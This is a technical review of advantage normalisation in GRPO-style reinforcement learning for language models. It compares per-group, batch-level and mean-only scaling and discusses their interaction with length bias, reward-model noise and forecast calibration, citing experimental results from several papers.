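The length factor matters more when dividing by the standard deviation has turned a tiny score gap into full-size advantages. Suppose a group contains a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response that scores 0.02 higher. If the Bradley-Terry formula held for these scores, a person would prefer the longer response 50.5% of the time. The table shows the weight on each token, leaving out the small constant δ and the factor 1/G. For methods that replace the length factor with a constant, the table uses 1,000 tokens.

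| Method | Advantages (short, long) | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | −1, +1 | −0.01 | +0.001 |
| No division by the standard deviation | −0.01, +0.01 | −0.0001 | +0.00001 |
| No length factor | −1, +1 | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Dr. GRPO (neither) | −0.01, +0.01 | −0.00001 | +0.00001 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both advantages 100 times larger. The length factor then gives each token in the short response ten times the weight of each token in the long one. If the short response had scored higher, the signs would be reversed but the sizes would be the same. So if scoring errors favoured the two lengths equally often, their effects would cancel on average, and the remaining noise would be largest for the tokens of short responses.

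A reward model biased toward one length would push the policy in the same direction in group after group. If it scores long responses higher, training repeatedly lowers the probability of the tokens in short ones, including the token that ends the response. The policy will then probably learn to stop later. If it scores short responses higher, the same large weight makes early stopping more likely.

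*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies, from the first uses of RLHF on language models up to 2026, in which reward model scores correlate with response length independently of quality. One cause is that longer responses are over-represented among those that annotators choose. The paper also cites evidence that responses grow longer during GRPO training with rubrics in place of a reward model trained on preferences. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and longer responses to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria.

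*PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic dataset for training models to follow instructions, found a milder preference for length. Across 5,000 prompts with five responses each, length and score had a correlation of 0.31, so length accounts for about 10% of the variance in scores. The longest response scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the scores, which is fair for the dataset as a whole. Some of the correlation may also reflect better content. But little else separates the responses in a nearly tied group, so even a mild preference for length can decide which of them get positive advantages.

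Fein and colleagues controlled for content more closely. For each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they took a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then had a language model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length preference would choose the correct answer equally often in its short and long versions, but none of the five reward models did. The older one, which favoured length, performed at chance when the correct answer was short. Several of the newer ones, which penalised length, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

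### Forecasts and proper scoring rules

The clearest experimental evidence against dividing by the standard deviation comes from models that learn to forecast. Their rewards take many values, as reward model scores do, and the paired runs differ only in whether they divide, whereas GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ in other ways too.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the reward is a proper scoring rule, subtracting only the mean preserves the incentive to forecast honestly, while dividing by each group's standard deviation can distort it. A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that reporting the true probabilities earns the best average score. One example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower Brier scores are better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward.

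The distortion arises because all the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so a single outcome determines every score. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. Both are equally far from the true probability and have the same expected Brier score, 0.34. After centring, the 90% forecasts have an advantage of +0.08 if the event happens and −0.32 if it does not. The average of these advantages, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is zero, so training does not favour either forecast.

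Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns +0.08 into +1 and −0.32 into −1, so a wrong forecast of 90% no longer loses four times as much as a right one gains. The average advantage of forecasting 90% becomes 0.8 − 0.2, or +0.6, and training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

Ye and colleagues derive a general formula for large groups. If q_k is the true probability of outcome k, and σ_k is the standard deviation of the scores when outcome k occurs, training with the division rewards forecasts as if the probability of outcome k were proportional to

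q_k / (σ_k + δ)

In the example, σ is 0.08 if the event happens and 0.32 if it does not, so training pushes the forecast towards about 94% instead of 80%. The two percentages match only if the scores have the same spread under every outcome. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability between outcomes. The forecast that training pushes towards also changes as the policy changes. The proof assumes that every forecaster in the group has seen the same evidence, but in actual training each attempt runs its own searches.

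Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. They used groups of 16 and ran two pairs of training runs. The runs in each pair differed only in whether advantages were divided by their standard deviation. One pair used the Brier score as the reward, and the other used the logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to the actual outcome. They evaluated each model on 3,188 forecasts of later events.

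| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Invalid forecasts with division | Invalid forecasts without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

In the paper's main evaluation, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with the division appears to have made its forecasts worse. Part of the gap in the first row comes from the 121 invalid forecasts, each scored 2, the worst possible score. Leaving them out gives scores of about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it. Invalid forecasts hardly affect the second row, where the gap is 0.09.

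The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly within either pair. The division mainly damaged calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and the models trained with it were overconfident. The confidence intervals cover variation among the test questions but not among repeated training runs. Still, two different rewards gave the same result, and the theory predicted that the division would distort the forecasts.

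An earlier experiment on yes-or-no outcomes also supports subtracting the mean only. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.292 when they divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 when they did not. Accuracy was 67% and 68%. Models trained with RLOO and PPO, which do not use this division, had calibration errors of 0.040 and 0.038. In a simpler simulation with known probabilities, the model trained with the division always chose the highest or lowest probability available.

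These results do not transfer directly to reward models. In forecasting, a random outcome changes the scores of the whole group, while a reward model normally gives the same text the same score. A closer parallel is a reward from a different human rater or AI judge for each group. Suppose four out of five judges slightly prefer a concise answer and the fifth finds it badly incomplete. Subtracting only the mean would weigh the one strong objection against the four mild preferences, as it does for forecasts. Dividing by the standard deviation as well would make all five judgements count about equally, so training would favour the concise answer.

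### Whether centring alone is unbiased

Supporters of subtracting only the mean say that it is unbiased apart from a constant factor. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. The paper compares each centred reward, r_i − m, with r_i − p, where m is the group's mean reward and p is the model's true success rate. The two agree when averaged over all groups, and the bias appears only when the average leaves out groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, which produce no update.

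If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight responses contain no correct response. Excluding those groups raises the average success rate from 10% to 17.6%, so the baseline in the remaining groups is too high by 0.076 on average. For prompts that the model solves more than half the time, the baseline is too low. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct responses to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong responses to easy prompts get too small a penalty.

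In this example, a correct response gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9. Nearly all of that difference comes from the harmless factor of 7/8 by which mean-only centring differs from RLOO, since 7/8 of 0.9 is about 0.79. The selection affects wrong responses more. Their average advantage in the remaining groups is −0.17 instead of −0.1.

None of this biases the gradient, because the groups that Yang and colleagues set aside would have contributed zero. Averaged over all groups, the update is still 7/8 of the gradient of the success rate. Replacing each unanimous group with a group for a new, randomly chosen prompt adds no bias either, since it enlarges every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor. But resampling the same prompt until it produces a mixed group would create a difficulty bias even without dividing by the standard deviation. It would multiply the weight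 of a prompt solved 10% of the time by 1.76 and leave the weight of one solved half the time almost unchanged.

Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error in the remaining groups. Their remedy gives correct responses more weight on prompts that are hard for the current model and less on easy ones. It raised GRPO's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.6 to 52.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains suggest that extra weight on hard prompts can help, which is evidence against treating every difficulty weight as a defect. They do not show that subtracting only the mean biases the gradient.

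Reward model scores almost never tie exactly, so a program that skips only exactly tied groups would keep nearly every group, and this bias would nearly disappear. It could return if a developer also skipped nearly tied groups. For rewards between 0 and 1, Yang and colleagues consider a rule that skips a group unless at least two of its scores differ by more than a threshold. They show that the centred advantages in the remaining groups are biased whenever the rule changes the expected group mean.

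Whether skipping groups with small gaps between their scores biases the expected mean depends on the distribution of the scores. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, a group's mean is statistically independent of the gaps between its scores, so skipping these groups does not shift the expected mean. Bias arises only if a group's mean is related to its spread. This could happen if good responses bunch together near the top of the reward model's range, because skipping tight groups would then remove mostly high-scoring ones. Yang and colleagues can guarantee the direction of the bias only in extreme cases. With groups of eight and a threshold of 0.1, the average reward would have to be below 0.0125 or above 0.9875.

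Skipping nearly tied groups also discards some real signal, unlike skipping exact ties. The loss is small with mean-only centring, because a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 has a mean squared advantage of only 0.0001, compared with 0.64 for a group with a standard deviation of 0.8. With per-group scaling, both groups have a mean squared advantage of 1, so a tiny change in one score could move a group across the threshold for skipping and add or remove its full weight.

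## The case for keeping the division

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a larger update to prompts whose rewards vary little. Liu and colleagues call this a bias, and when scores are noisy it also amplifies the error. Defenders of standard GRPO reply that these prompts often need the larger update. It may be safe on them, they may hardly improve without it, or the reward model may score them on a narrower scale.

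### A step size for each prompt

The gradient gives the direction in which expected reward rises fastest at the model's current parameters. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is low, training can take a long step before the gradient becomes inaccurate. If curvature never exceeds L, a standard safe step size is 1/L.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* proves that a prompt's reward variance limits its curvature. The proof uses a simplified policy, which describes each possible response by a fixed list of features and turns weighted sums of those features into probabilities. Rewards are 0 or 1, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses, then

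curvature of the prompt's expected reward ≤ 4X²s²

where X measures the size of the features. The limit is X² for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 0.19X² for one that it solves 5% of the time.

Because s changes as the model moves, the paper guarantees only that the curvature stays below 2.5X²s over the whole region that one GRPO step can reach. A safe step is then proportional to 1/s, and GRPO's division by s produces such a step for every prompt. Dividing by s² instead would seem right if s stayed fixed.

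Two theorems then compare training with and without the division. They assume exact gradients and prompts whose updates do not affect one another. Each theorem limits how large a prompt's gradient can remain after T steps, which indicates how fast training approaches a point where the expected reward stops rising. The limit with the division equals the limit without it, multiplied by

C = 2.5 × (average of s over the course of training)

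Averaging C over all the prompts gives C(T). The division has the better guarantee if C(T) is below 1, which means that the average s is below 0.4. A prompt has an s of 0.4 when the model solves it 20% or 80% of the time.

The threshold of 0.4 comes from the step sizes in the theorems. Mean-only centring uses 1/X², while GRPO uses 0.4/X² divided by s, so GRPO takes the longer step whenever s is below 0.4. If s were 0.2 on every prompt throughout training, mean-only centring with twice the learning rate would take the same steps as GRPO. Unless s differs between prompts or changes during training, then, a better learning rate can do everything the division does.

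### Experiments on mathematics problems

An earlier version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* tested the idea on synthetic tasks and GSM8K, and the latest version adds MATH problems and a larger model. In the smaller experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easy and hard subsets of GSM8K with groups of eight. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of final accuracy, in percent, over three runs.

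| Method | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-group scaling | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch-level scaling | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| Mean-only centring | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

Per-group scaling beat mean-only centring by 2.1 to 4.2 points, even though all three methods used the learning rate that suited mean-only centring best. Its lead over batch-level scaling was smaller, and on the hard problems it was 1.8 points, not much larger than the variation between runs.

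For the first 100 steps of training, the three methods performed alike, because many groups had all their answers right or all wrong and the rest had similar success rates. Between steps 100 and 300 the success rates spread out, and per-group scaling pulled ahead of mean-only centring by about 3 points on the easy problems and 7 on the hard ones. The gap narrowed after step 300. By then, gradients from different prompts were more strongly related, so an update for one prompt interfered more with others. Accuracy on the easy problems was also close to its ceiling.

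These phases fit the theory better than the condition C(T) < 1 does. C(T) stayed below 1 throughout, even in the first phase, when the division made no difference, and ended at 0.28 on the easy problems and 0.45 on the hard ones. The researchers also tested whether variance is correlated with curvature, using an easily computed substitute for curvature based on the gradients of log-probabilities. The correlation was 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training, and not significant when they measured them at different points.

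For a 7-billion-parameter model, the results depended on the training problems. After one training run per method on the harder MATH problems, per-group scaling scored about 6 points higher than mean-only centring and about 2 points higher than batch-level scaling on AMC, a set of competition problems. A larger test used three runs per method and problems of every level, 68% of which the model could solve at the start. Late in training, accuracy on those problems was 85.9% with per-group scaling, 86.1% with mean-only centring and 85.4% with batch-level scaling. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points, so these results are statistically indistinguishable. *Magistral* (2025) likewise reports no significant difference between the three methods.

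*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* attributes the 7B result mainly to the model's high starting accuracy, which left few prompts with mixed groups, and those few had similar success rates. The division can reweight mixed groups of eight by at most a factor of 1.5, but this limit alone cannot explain the result, because it also applied to the smaller model, where the division did help.

### Choosing prompts by their standard deviation

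The 7B experiment also tested IS-GRPO, a variant the paper introduces. IS-GRPO draws each prompt with a probability proportional to s and then applies GRPO's normalised update. A prompt with a small s is drawn less often but gets a larger update each time, and the two effects cancel. The expected update therefore follows the gradient of the plain average reward, the objective Liu and colleagues want to preserve. The convergence proof for IS-GRPO also holds when updates on different prompts interfere.

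IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above mean-only centring. Its lead was largest early on, at 3.5 points after 50 steps. By around then, the program had tried every prompt once and could stop drawing the solved ones. Much of the gain may therefore come from skipping solved prompts rather than from the scaling.

IS-GRPO could suit noisy scores better than standard GRPO does. In the earlier batch of two prompts, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.005 for prompt A and 0.112 for prompt B, where they were nearly tied. IS-GRPO would draw A about nine times as often as B. Scoring error would then make up about 9% of the total squared advantage, compared with 40% under standard GRPO and 2% under mean-only centring. These figures assume that each prompt's standard deviation is known, whereas in practice the program keeps a running estimate. The paper's tests of IS-GRPO used only 0/1 rewards.

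### What survives when scores contain error

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* leaves training with reward models to future work, but part of its proof carries over. The 0/1 rewards and the single correct answer enter only in the last steps. Before that, the proof shows that

curvature ≤ X² (largest |v_j| + 2‖v‖), with v_j = π_j (r_j − r̄)

where π_j is the probability of response j, r_j is its score, r̄ is the average score and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. For scores of any kind,

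‖v‖² = Σ π_j² (r_j − r̄)² ≤ Σ π_j (r_j − r̄)² = s²

because no probability exceeds 1. No single entry of v can exceed the vector's length, so the curvature is at most 3X²s. This bound is proportional to the quantity by which GRPO divides. Halving every score on a prompt halves its gradient, its curvature and its s together, and dividing by s undoes the change.

The threshold of 0.4 relies on 0/1 rewards, whose standard deviation s cannot exceed 0.5, so it does not carry over to reward model scores. The general argument for a step proportional to 1/s still applies, provided the gradients are exact. It holds even if part of s is scoring error, because a reward model's errors are part of the function that training optimizes.

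The argument then guarantees that the score will rise, but quality may not rise with it. On prompt B, error accounts for four-fifths of the variance. GRPO's step there is short enough to raise the score safely, and even shorter than the curvature of true quality alone would require, because error makes s larger. But the gradient it follows may point mostly toward responses that the reward model overrates, which a bound on curvature cannot detect.

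The assumption of exact gradients is less realistic for nearly tied prompts than for others. A real program estimates each gradient from a few responses, and *RAGEN-2* shows that the division makes the noise in that estimate grow as the reward variance shrinks. If prompt B's updates affected only prompt B, the noise would do limited harm, because B's expected score is nearly flat and a wrong step barely lowers it. The theorem for standard GRPO assumes this separation between prompts, which is the weakest assumption when scores are noisy. In the 1.5B experiment, the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first but became more related over time, so noise from one prompt increasingly disturbed the others.

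### Small spread and slow learning

A small standard deviation s in a prompt's scores slows learning even when every score is accurate. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the norm of a prompt's expected gradient is at most a constant times s^(2/3), where the constant depends on the network and the length of the response. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, this limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit applies whether the average reward is high or low, so a model can get stuck on prompts where nearly all its responses are equally bad.

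Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and prompts with little spread still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest. Dividing by s rescales each prompt's contribution separately. In the paper's experiments, which used PPO with Adam, average reward changed less on prompts with a small initial spread. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48, compared with 0.05 when the researchers trained the model on correct answers instead.

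Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, apply the same idea to reward models. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score, because a policy that barely changes cannot improve much by any measure. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give the policy an almost flat objective.

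To test this, Razin and colleagues treated one strong reward model as the true measure of quality. They made a low-variance copy by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which left every ranking correct. The copy had an average variance of 0.111. Five reward models they trained themselves had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Even so, a model with 2.8 billion parameters improved in true quality significantly more slowly when trained on the copy than on less accurate reward models.

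The correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true quality after one epoch was 0.83 in the main experiment, but between 0.26 and 0.41 in repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy. High variance helps only while the reward model is accurate enough. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and could fall.

These runs used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would have undone most of the damage. Suppose a group's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 before the shrinking and 0.0005 after it. With a δ of 0.0001, dividing by the standard deviation would make the advantages about 17% smaller than full size, while only subtracting the mean would leave them 1,000 times smaller than before. The copy is close to an ideal case for the division because half of the prompts had perfect rankings that training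 could barely use, and partly because the scores contained no error by construction.

Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but with four public reward models instead of the shrunken copy. They sampled two responses per prompt, and standard GRPO keeps only the sign of the score difference in a group of two. For two of the three language models, the reward model with the lowest variance now gave the largest gain in true quality, though for one of those two, all four gains were within 0.02 of one another. The reward models also differed in accuracy, so these runs do not isolate the effect of the division.

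How much the division can compensate for a small spread in scores depends on why the spread is small. If real differences in quality are compressed into a narrow range of scores, dividing restores them. If good responses are rare, dividing helps less. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight, and a group of identical 0/1 rewards gives no update under any scaling. Even in mixed groups, Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update with 0/1 rewards remains proportional to the standard deviation s after the division. If the responses are equally good, the division enlarges scoring errors to the same scale as real differences.

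Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that goes further than dividing. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, they cite the result on low variance and spread the scores in each group as far apart as possible while keeping their order and probability-weighted average. They report significantly faster training than with ordinary GRPO. But GRPO already cancels any uniform stretching of a group's scores, so the larger variance alone cannot explain the gain, and the shape of the scores must matter. Their method moves most scores to the top or bottom of the allowed range, with at most one value in between, which makes them resemble 0/1 rewards. In a nearly tied group, this turns tiny gaps between scores into the largest possible ones.

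### Scores on different scales

The remaining argument for the division is that a wider spread in scores may not reflect a wider spread in quality. For example, four responses to prompt D and four to prompt E could be equally far apart in quality, yet the reward model's scores could be spread ten times as widely on D.

| Response | Score on D | Score on E | Mean-only, D | Mean-only, E | Per-group scaling, D and E |
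|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 9 | 2.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.34 |
| Second | 5 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | 1.8 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| Worst | −3 | 1.4 | −6 | −0.6 | −1.34 |

With mean-only centring, prompt D accounts for 99% of the squared advantage, although its responses differ no more in quality than E's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores imply that people prefer the best response to the second-best 98% of the time on D and 60% of the time on E. If the real rates are equal, the reward model must be miscalibrated on at least one of the prompts. Per-group scaling removes this miscalibration, which mean-only centring passes on to the policy.

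The division also makes settings easier to transfer between reward models. If a developer switches to a reward model whose scores are spread twice as widely, every advantage doubles under mean-only centring. Adam largely cancels this constant factor, but the KL penalty in the GRPO objective does not grow with the scores, so its strength relative to the reward halves. With per-group scaling, the same learning rate and KL coefficient β continue to work. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would achieve this too, so the case for dividing group by group depends on differences in scale within a batch.

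Reinforcement learning on several tasks at once has long faced the problem that tasks with naturally larger rewards get too much emphasis. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, describes normalising rewards across tasks as good practice for this reason. It recommends the same for language models when reward sizes differ between prompts, tasks or datasets.

*GoLongRL* (2026) measured the imbalance. It trains models to work with long documents on nine kinds of task, each with its own scoring rule, such as exact match, word overlap or ranking quality. It computed the average absolute advantage for each task, then divided the standard deviation of these nine averages by their mean, so a lower figure means more even treatment of the tasks. The figure was 0.54 with mean-only centring, 0.34 with per-group scaling, and 0.18 with division by one typical standard deviation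 per task.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation did even out the tasks, but using a single scale for each task did so better and also preserved the differences between prompts within a task. In training, the method with task-level scales averaged 63.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for per-group scaling. However, that method also reweighted prompts by difficulty, and changing one setting of the reweighting moved its average between 61.3 and 63.0, so the comparison is weak evidence about which scale trains better. *GoLongRL* did not report a training run with mean-only centring.

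The scoring rules in *GoLongRL* differ in scale, but they compare responses with reference answers, so they have no learned scoring error. With a reward model, the argument from scale depends on whether the error shrinks along with the scores. If scoring error had a standard deviation of 0.2 on every prompt, and the scores in the table were free of it, adding the error would give prompt D a reliability of almost 100% and prompt E a reliability of 83%. Dividing would still mostly recover real differences. On a prompt F with scores spread one tenth as widely as E's, reliability would be about 5%, and dividing would produce full-size advantages that were almost entirely error.

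Suppose a reward model scores responses to prompt E reliably, and on prompt F it shrinks both the real differences between responses and its own errors by the same factor. Its scores on F are then as reliable as those on E, and dividing by the standard deviation mostly recovers real differences on both. Li, Zhang and colleagues left the division out of DARLING but consider it helpful when rewards are reliable. However, a developer cannot tell from a group's standard deviation alone whether the errors have shrunk along with the scores.

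## The case for one scale across the batch

Batch-level scaling subtracts each group's mean, as GRPO does, but then divides every centred score in the batch by the same number. For response i to prompt j,

A_ij = (r_ij − m_j) / (S + δ)

where S is the standard deviation of all the centred scores in the batch. If the groups are equally large, S² is the average of their variances.

In the earlier batch of two prompts, the scores had a variance of 1.01 on prompt A and 0.0125 on the nearly tied prompt B. The average variance is 0.511, and its square root gives an S of about 0.72. A typical advantage is then 1.41 on A and 0.16 on B, which preserves the ninefold difference in the spread of the scores. Per-group scaling would make both 1. Scoring error makes up about 2% of the total squared advantage, the same as under mean-only centring, because dividing every advantage by the same constant doesn't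 change the proportions.

Dividing by the constant S keeps the overall size of the advantages fixed, with their squares averaging 1 in every batch, whichever reward model supplies the scores. S is also a much steadier estimate than one group's standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed and have the same spread on every prompt, the sampling error is about 27% for a group of eight and about 2% for a batch of 128 such groups.

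### Which mean and which standard deviation

Several different calculations are called batch normalisation. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two. The basic method samples one response per prompt, which leaves room for more prompts but provides no group mean. It subtracts a KL penalty from each reward, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. The second method, REINFORCE++ w/ Baseline, samples several responses per prompt and subtracts the group mean before dividing by the batch standard deviation.

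*Magistral* uses the second calculation within each minibatch, the set of responses used for one optimisation step. It also subtracts the minibatch's mean advantage, which is already zero if the minibatch contains only whole groups. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine a group mean and a batch standard deviation with a loss averaged over all tokens, and call the result Lite PPO.

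The choice of mean matters more for reward models than for checkers, because reward model scores have an arbitrary offset on each prompt. Suppose the scores average 3 on prompt A and −3 on prompt B. The table gives the average advantage on each prompt, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Mean subtracted | Standard deviation taken over | Advantages on A | Advantages on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Raw scores | 0.97 ± 0.33 | −0.97 ± 0.04 |
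| Group | Raw scores | 0 ± 0.33 | 0 ± 0.04 |
| Group | Centred scores | 0 ± 1.41 | 0 ± 0.16 |

With the batch mean as the baseline, training pushes up nearly every response to A and pushes down every response to B. These pushes cancel over many samples, as they do with any baseline that hardly depends on the individual response. Until then, they add noise, and on B they are about 27 times as large as the differences between responses.

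The second and third rows differ only in overall size. The variance of the raw scores equals S² plus the variance of the group means, so prompt offsets inflate it and shrink every advantage. According to the *REINFORCE++* page in the documentation for Swift, a training library, the GRPO setting uses the standard deviation of the original rewards, while the REINFORCE++ setting uses that of the centred rewards. With a reward model, changing the mix of prompts could therefore change the step size under the GRPO setting even if no group's spread had changed.

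### The argument from bias

Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that per-group scaling is biased. Their proof considers a single prompt whose rewards are normally distributed with variance σ². An unusually good or bad response raises its own group's standard deviation and so shrinks its own advantage. If a response lies ε from the prompt's true mean, the expected variance of its group of eight is

0.77σ² + 0.11ε²

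The multiplier for a response two standard deviations from the mean is therefore about 20% smaller than for an average response.

The bias in the proof disappears as the group grows, unlike the difficulty bias that Dr. GRPO removes, which would give prompts with narrow scores extra weight even in infinitely large groups. Under the proof's definition, an estimator is also unbiased only if the expected advantage equals ε exactly. Even mean-only centring fails that test, because it multiplies the expected advantage by 7/8, which is harmless. The better argument for a batch-wide constant is that it treats all prompts alike, but the proof can't show this benefit because it covers only one prompt.

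When a group's scores are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation multiplies the score differences by a very large number, but no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. Hu, Liu and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they write that advantages explode in such groups.

### The argument from convergence

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents that act over several turns, compares the two kinds of scaling using a theory called mirror learning. In this theory, a policy update maximises the expected advantage minus a drift term that penalises moving away from the current policy. If the drift is never negative, and both it and its gradient are zero at the current policy, an exact update cannot lower the expected reward.

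Suppose training divides a prompt's advantages by that prompt's standard deviation s. For policy changes too small to trigger clipping, the implied drift is

(1 − 1/s) × (expected advantage of the new policy)

This is negative for every policy that improves on the current one if s is below 1, and for every policy that does worse if s is above 1. The condition holds only if s equals 1 on every prompt, so the guarantee is lost. Dividing the whole batch by S multiplies the objective by a single positive number, so the same policy maximises it and the guarantee still holds.

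Training can still succeed without this guarantee. A positive multiplier does not change which policy is best for a single prompt, so the multipliers matter only when prompts compete, as in the objection about difficulty bias. The theorem also assumes exact advantages and a complete maximisation at each step, and its guarantee applies to the score, including any error in it.

Hu, Fu and colleagues tested three versions of their algorithm on Qwen3-14B, sampling eight attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld and BFCL v4, averaged over four attempts. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps, while BFCL v4 tests calling software functions.

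| Scaling | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only centring | 39.9 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Per-group scaling | 62.4 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| Batch-level scaling | 63.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 |

Batch-level and per-group scaling are practically tied. The low score for mean-only centring is surprising, because the theory implies that dividing by a batch constant should not change the best policy. The 14-point gap probably comes from practical factors the theory omits, such as step size and the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. All three versions appear to have used the same learning rate, so a higher rate for mean-only centring might have closed some of the gap.

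### Comparisons on mathematics problems

*Tricks or Traps?*, a study by Alibaba and several universities, tested normalisation methods in a common framework. The researchers trained 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, using 128 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt, and rewards from a checker. The easy set came from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, and the hard set from the DeepMath collection.

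One experiment removed the division and kept the rest of the normalisation. On the easy problems, the model soon answered almost everything correctly, the standard deviation of the rewards became small, and training with the division became unstable. Removing the division improved both stability and accuracy. On the hard problems, the rewards stayed spread out, and removing the division made little difference.

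The text and the results caption describe the method that divides by the standard deviation as batch-level normalisation, so the experiment shows a weakness of batch-level scaling rather than of standard GRPO's per-group scaling. If 99% of all answers are correct, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a wrong answer gets an advantage of about −10 when training uses the batch's mean and standard deviation. With eight responses per group, per-group scaling would never give an advantage below −2.65.

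A second experiment kept the group mean and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. Batch-level scaling did clearly better on base models of both sizes. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that it prevents excessive updates by shrinking the gradients. This explanation fits data of medium difficulty. When half the answers are correct, the raw rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the batch-level multiplier is 2, while per-group scaling multiplies mixed groups of eight by 2 to 3. At 95% accuracy, however, the batch-level multiplier would be 4.6, which is above the per-group maximum for 0/1 rewards. All the runs used the same learning rate, so differences in step size, whether larger or smaller, may explain part of the result.

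*Magistral* compared minibatch scaling, per-group scaling and no scaling, and found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in the growth of response length. Its rewards also came from automatic checks, but were not purely 0/1. A response earned 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for keeping to the user's language, and lost up to 0.1 for excessive length. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct but one misses the language bonus. Per-group scaling gives that response an advantage of −2.65, while dividing by a minibatch standard deviation of 0.4 gives −0.22. Shrinking such penalties may not have improved results because these groups were too rare to matter, or because the penalties pointed in a useful direction anyway.

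In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, per-group scaling beat batch-level scaling by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a small model. *REINFORCE++* reports better results with batch-level scaling. A 7-billion-parameter model that solved math problems with Python tools averaged 24.1% on five competition benchmarks when trained with REINFORCE++ w/ Baseline and 22.6% when trained with GRPO. However, AIME 2025 alone accounts for about 70% of that lead, and the two methods also used different estimates of the KL penalty.

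Hu, Liu and colleagues also cite what they call third-party validation. Their sources include ScaleRL, a large study that found batch-level normalisation slightly better in both efficiency and final performance, and *Tricks or Traps?*. The latter is not fully independent, because Jian Hu, first author of *REINFORCE++*, co-wrote it.

### A test with a learned reward model

All of these comparisons used verifiable rewards, but *REINFORCE++* also includes one test with a Bradley-Terry reward model, which Hu, Liu and colleagues trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, then evaluated that model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests.

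| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
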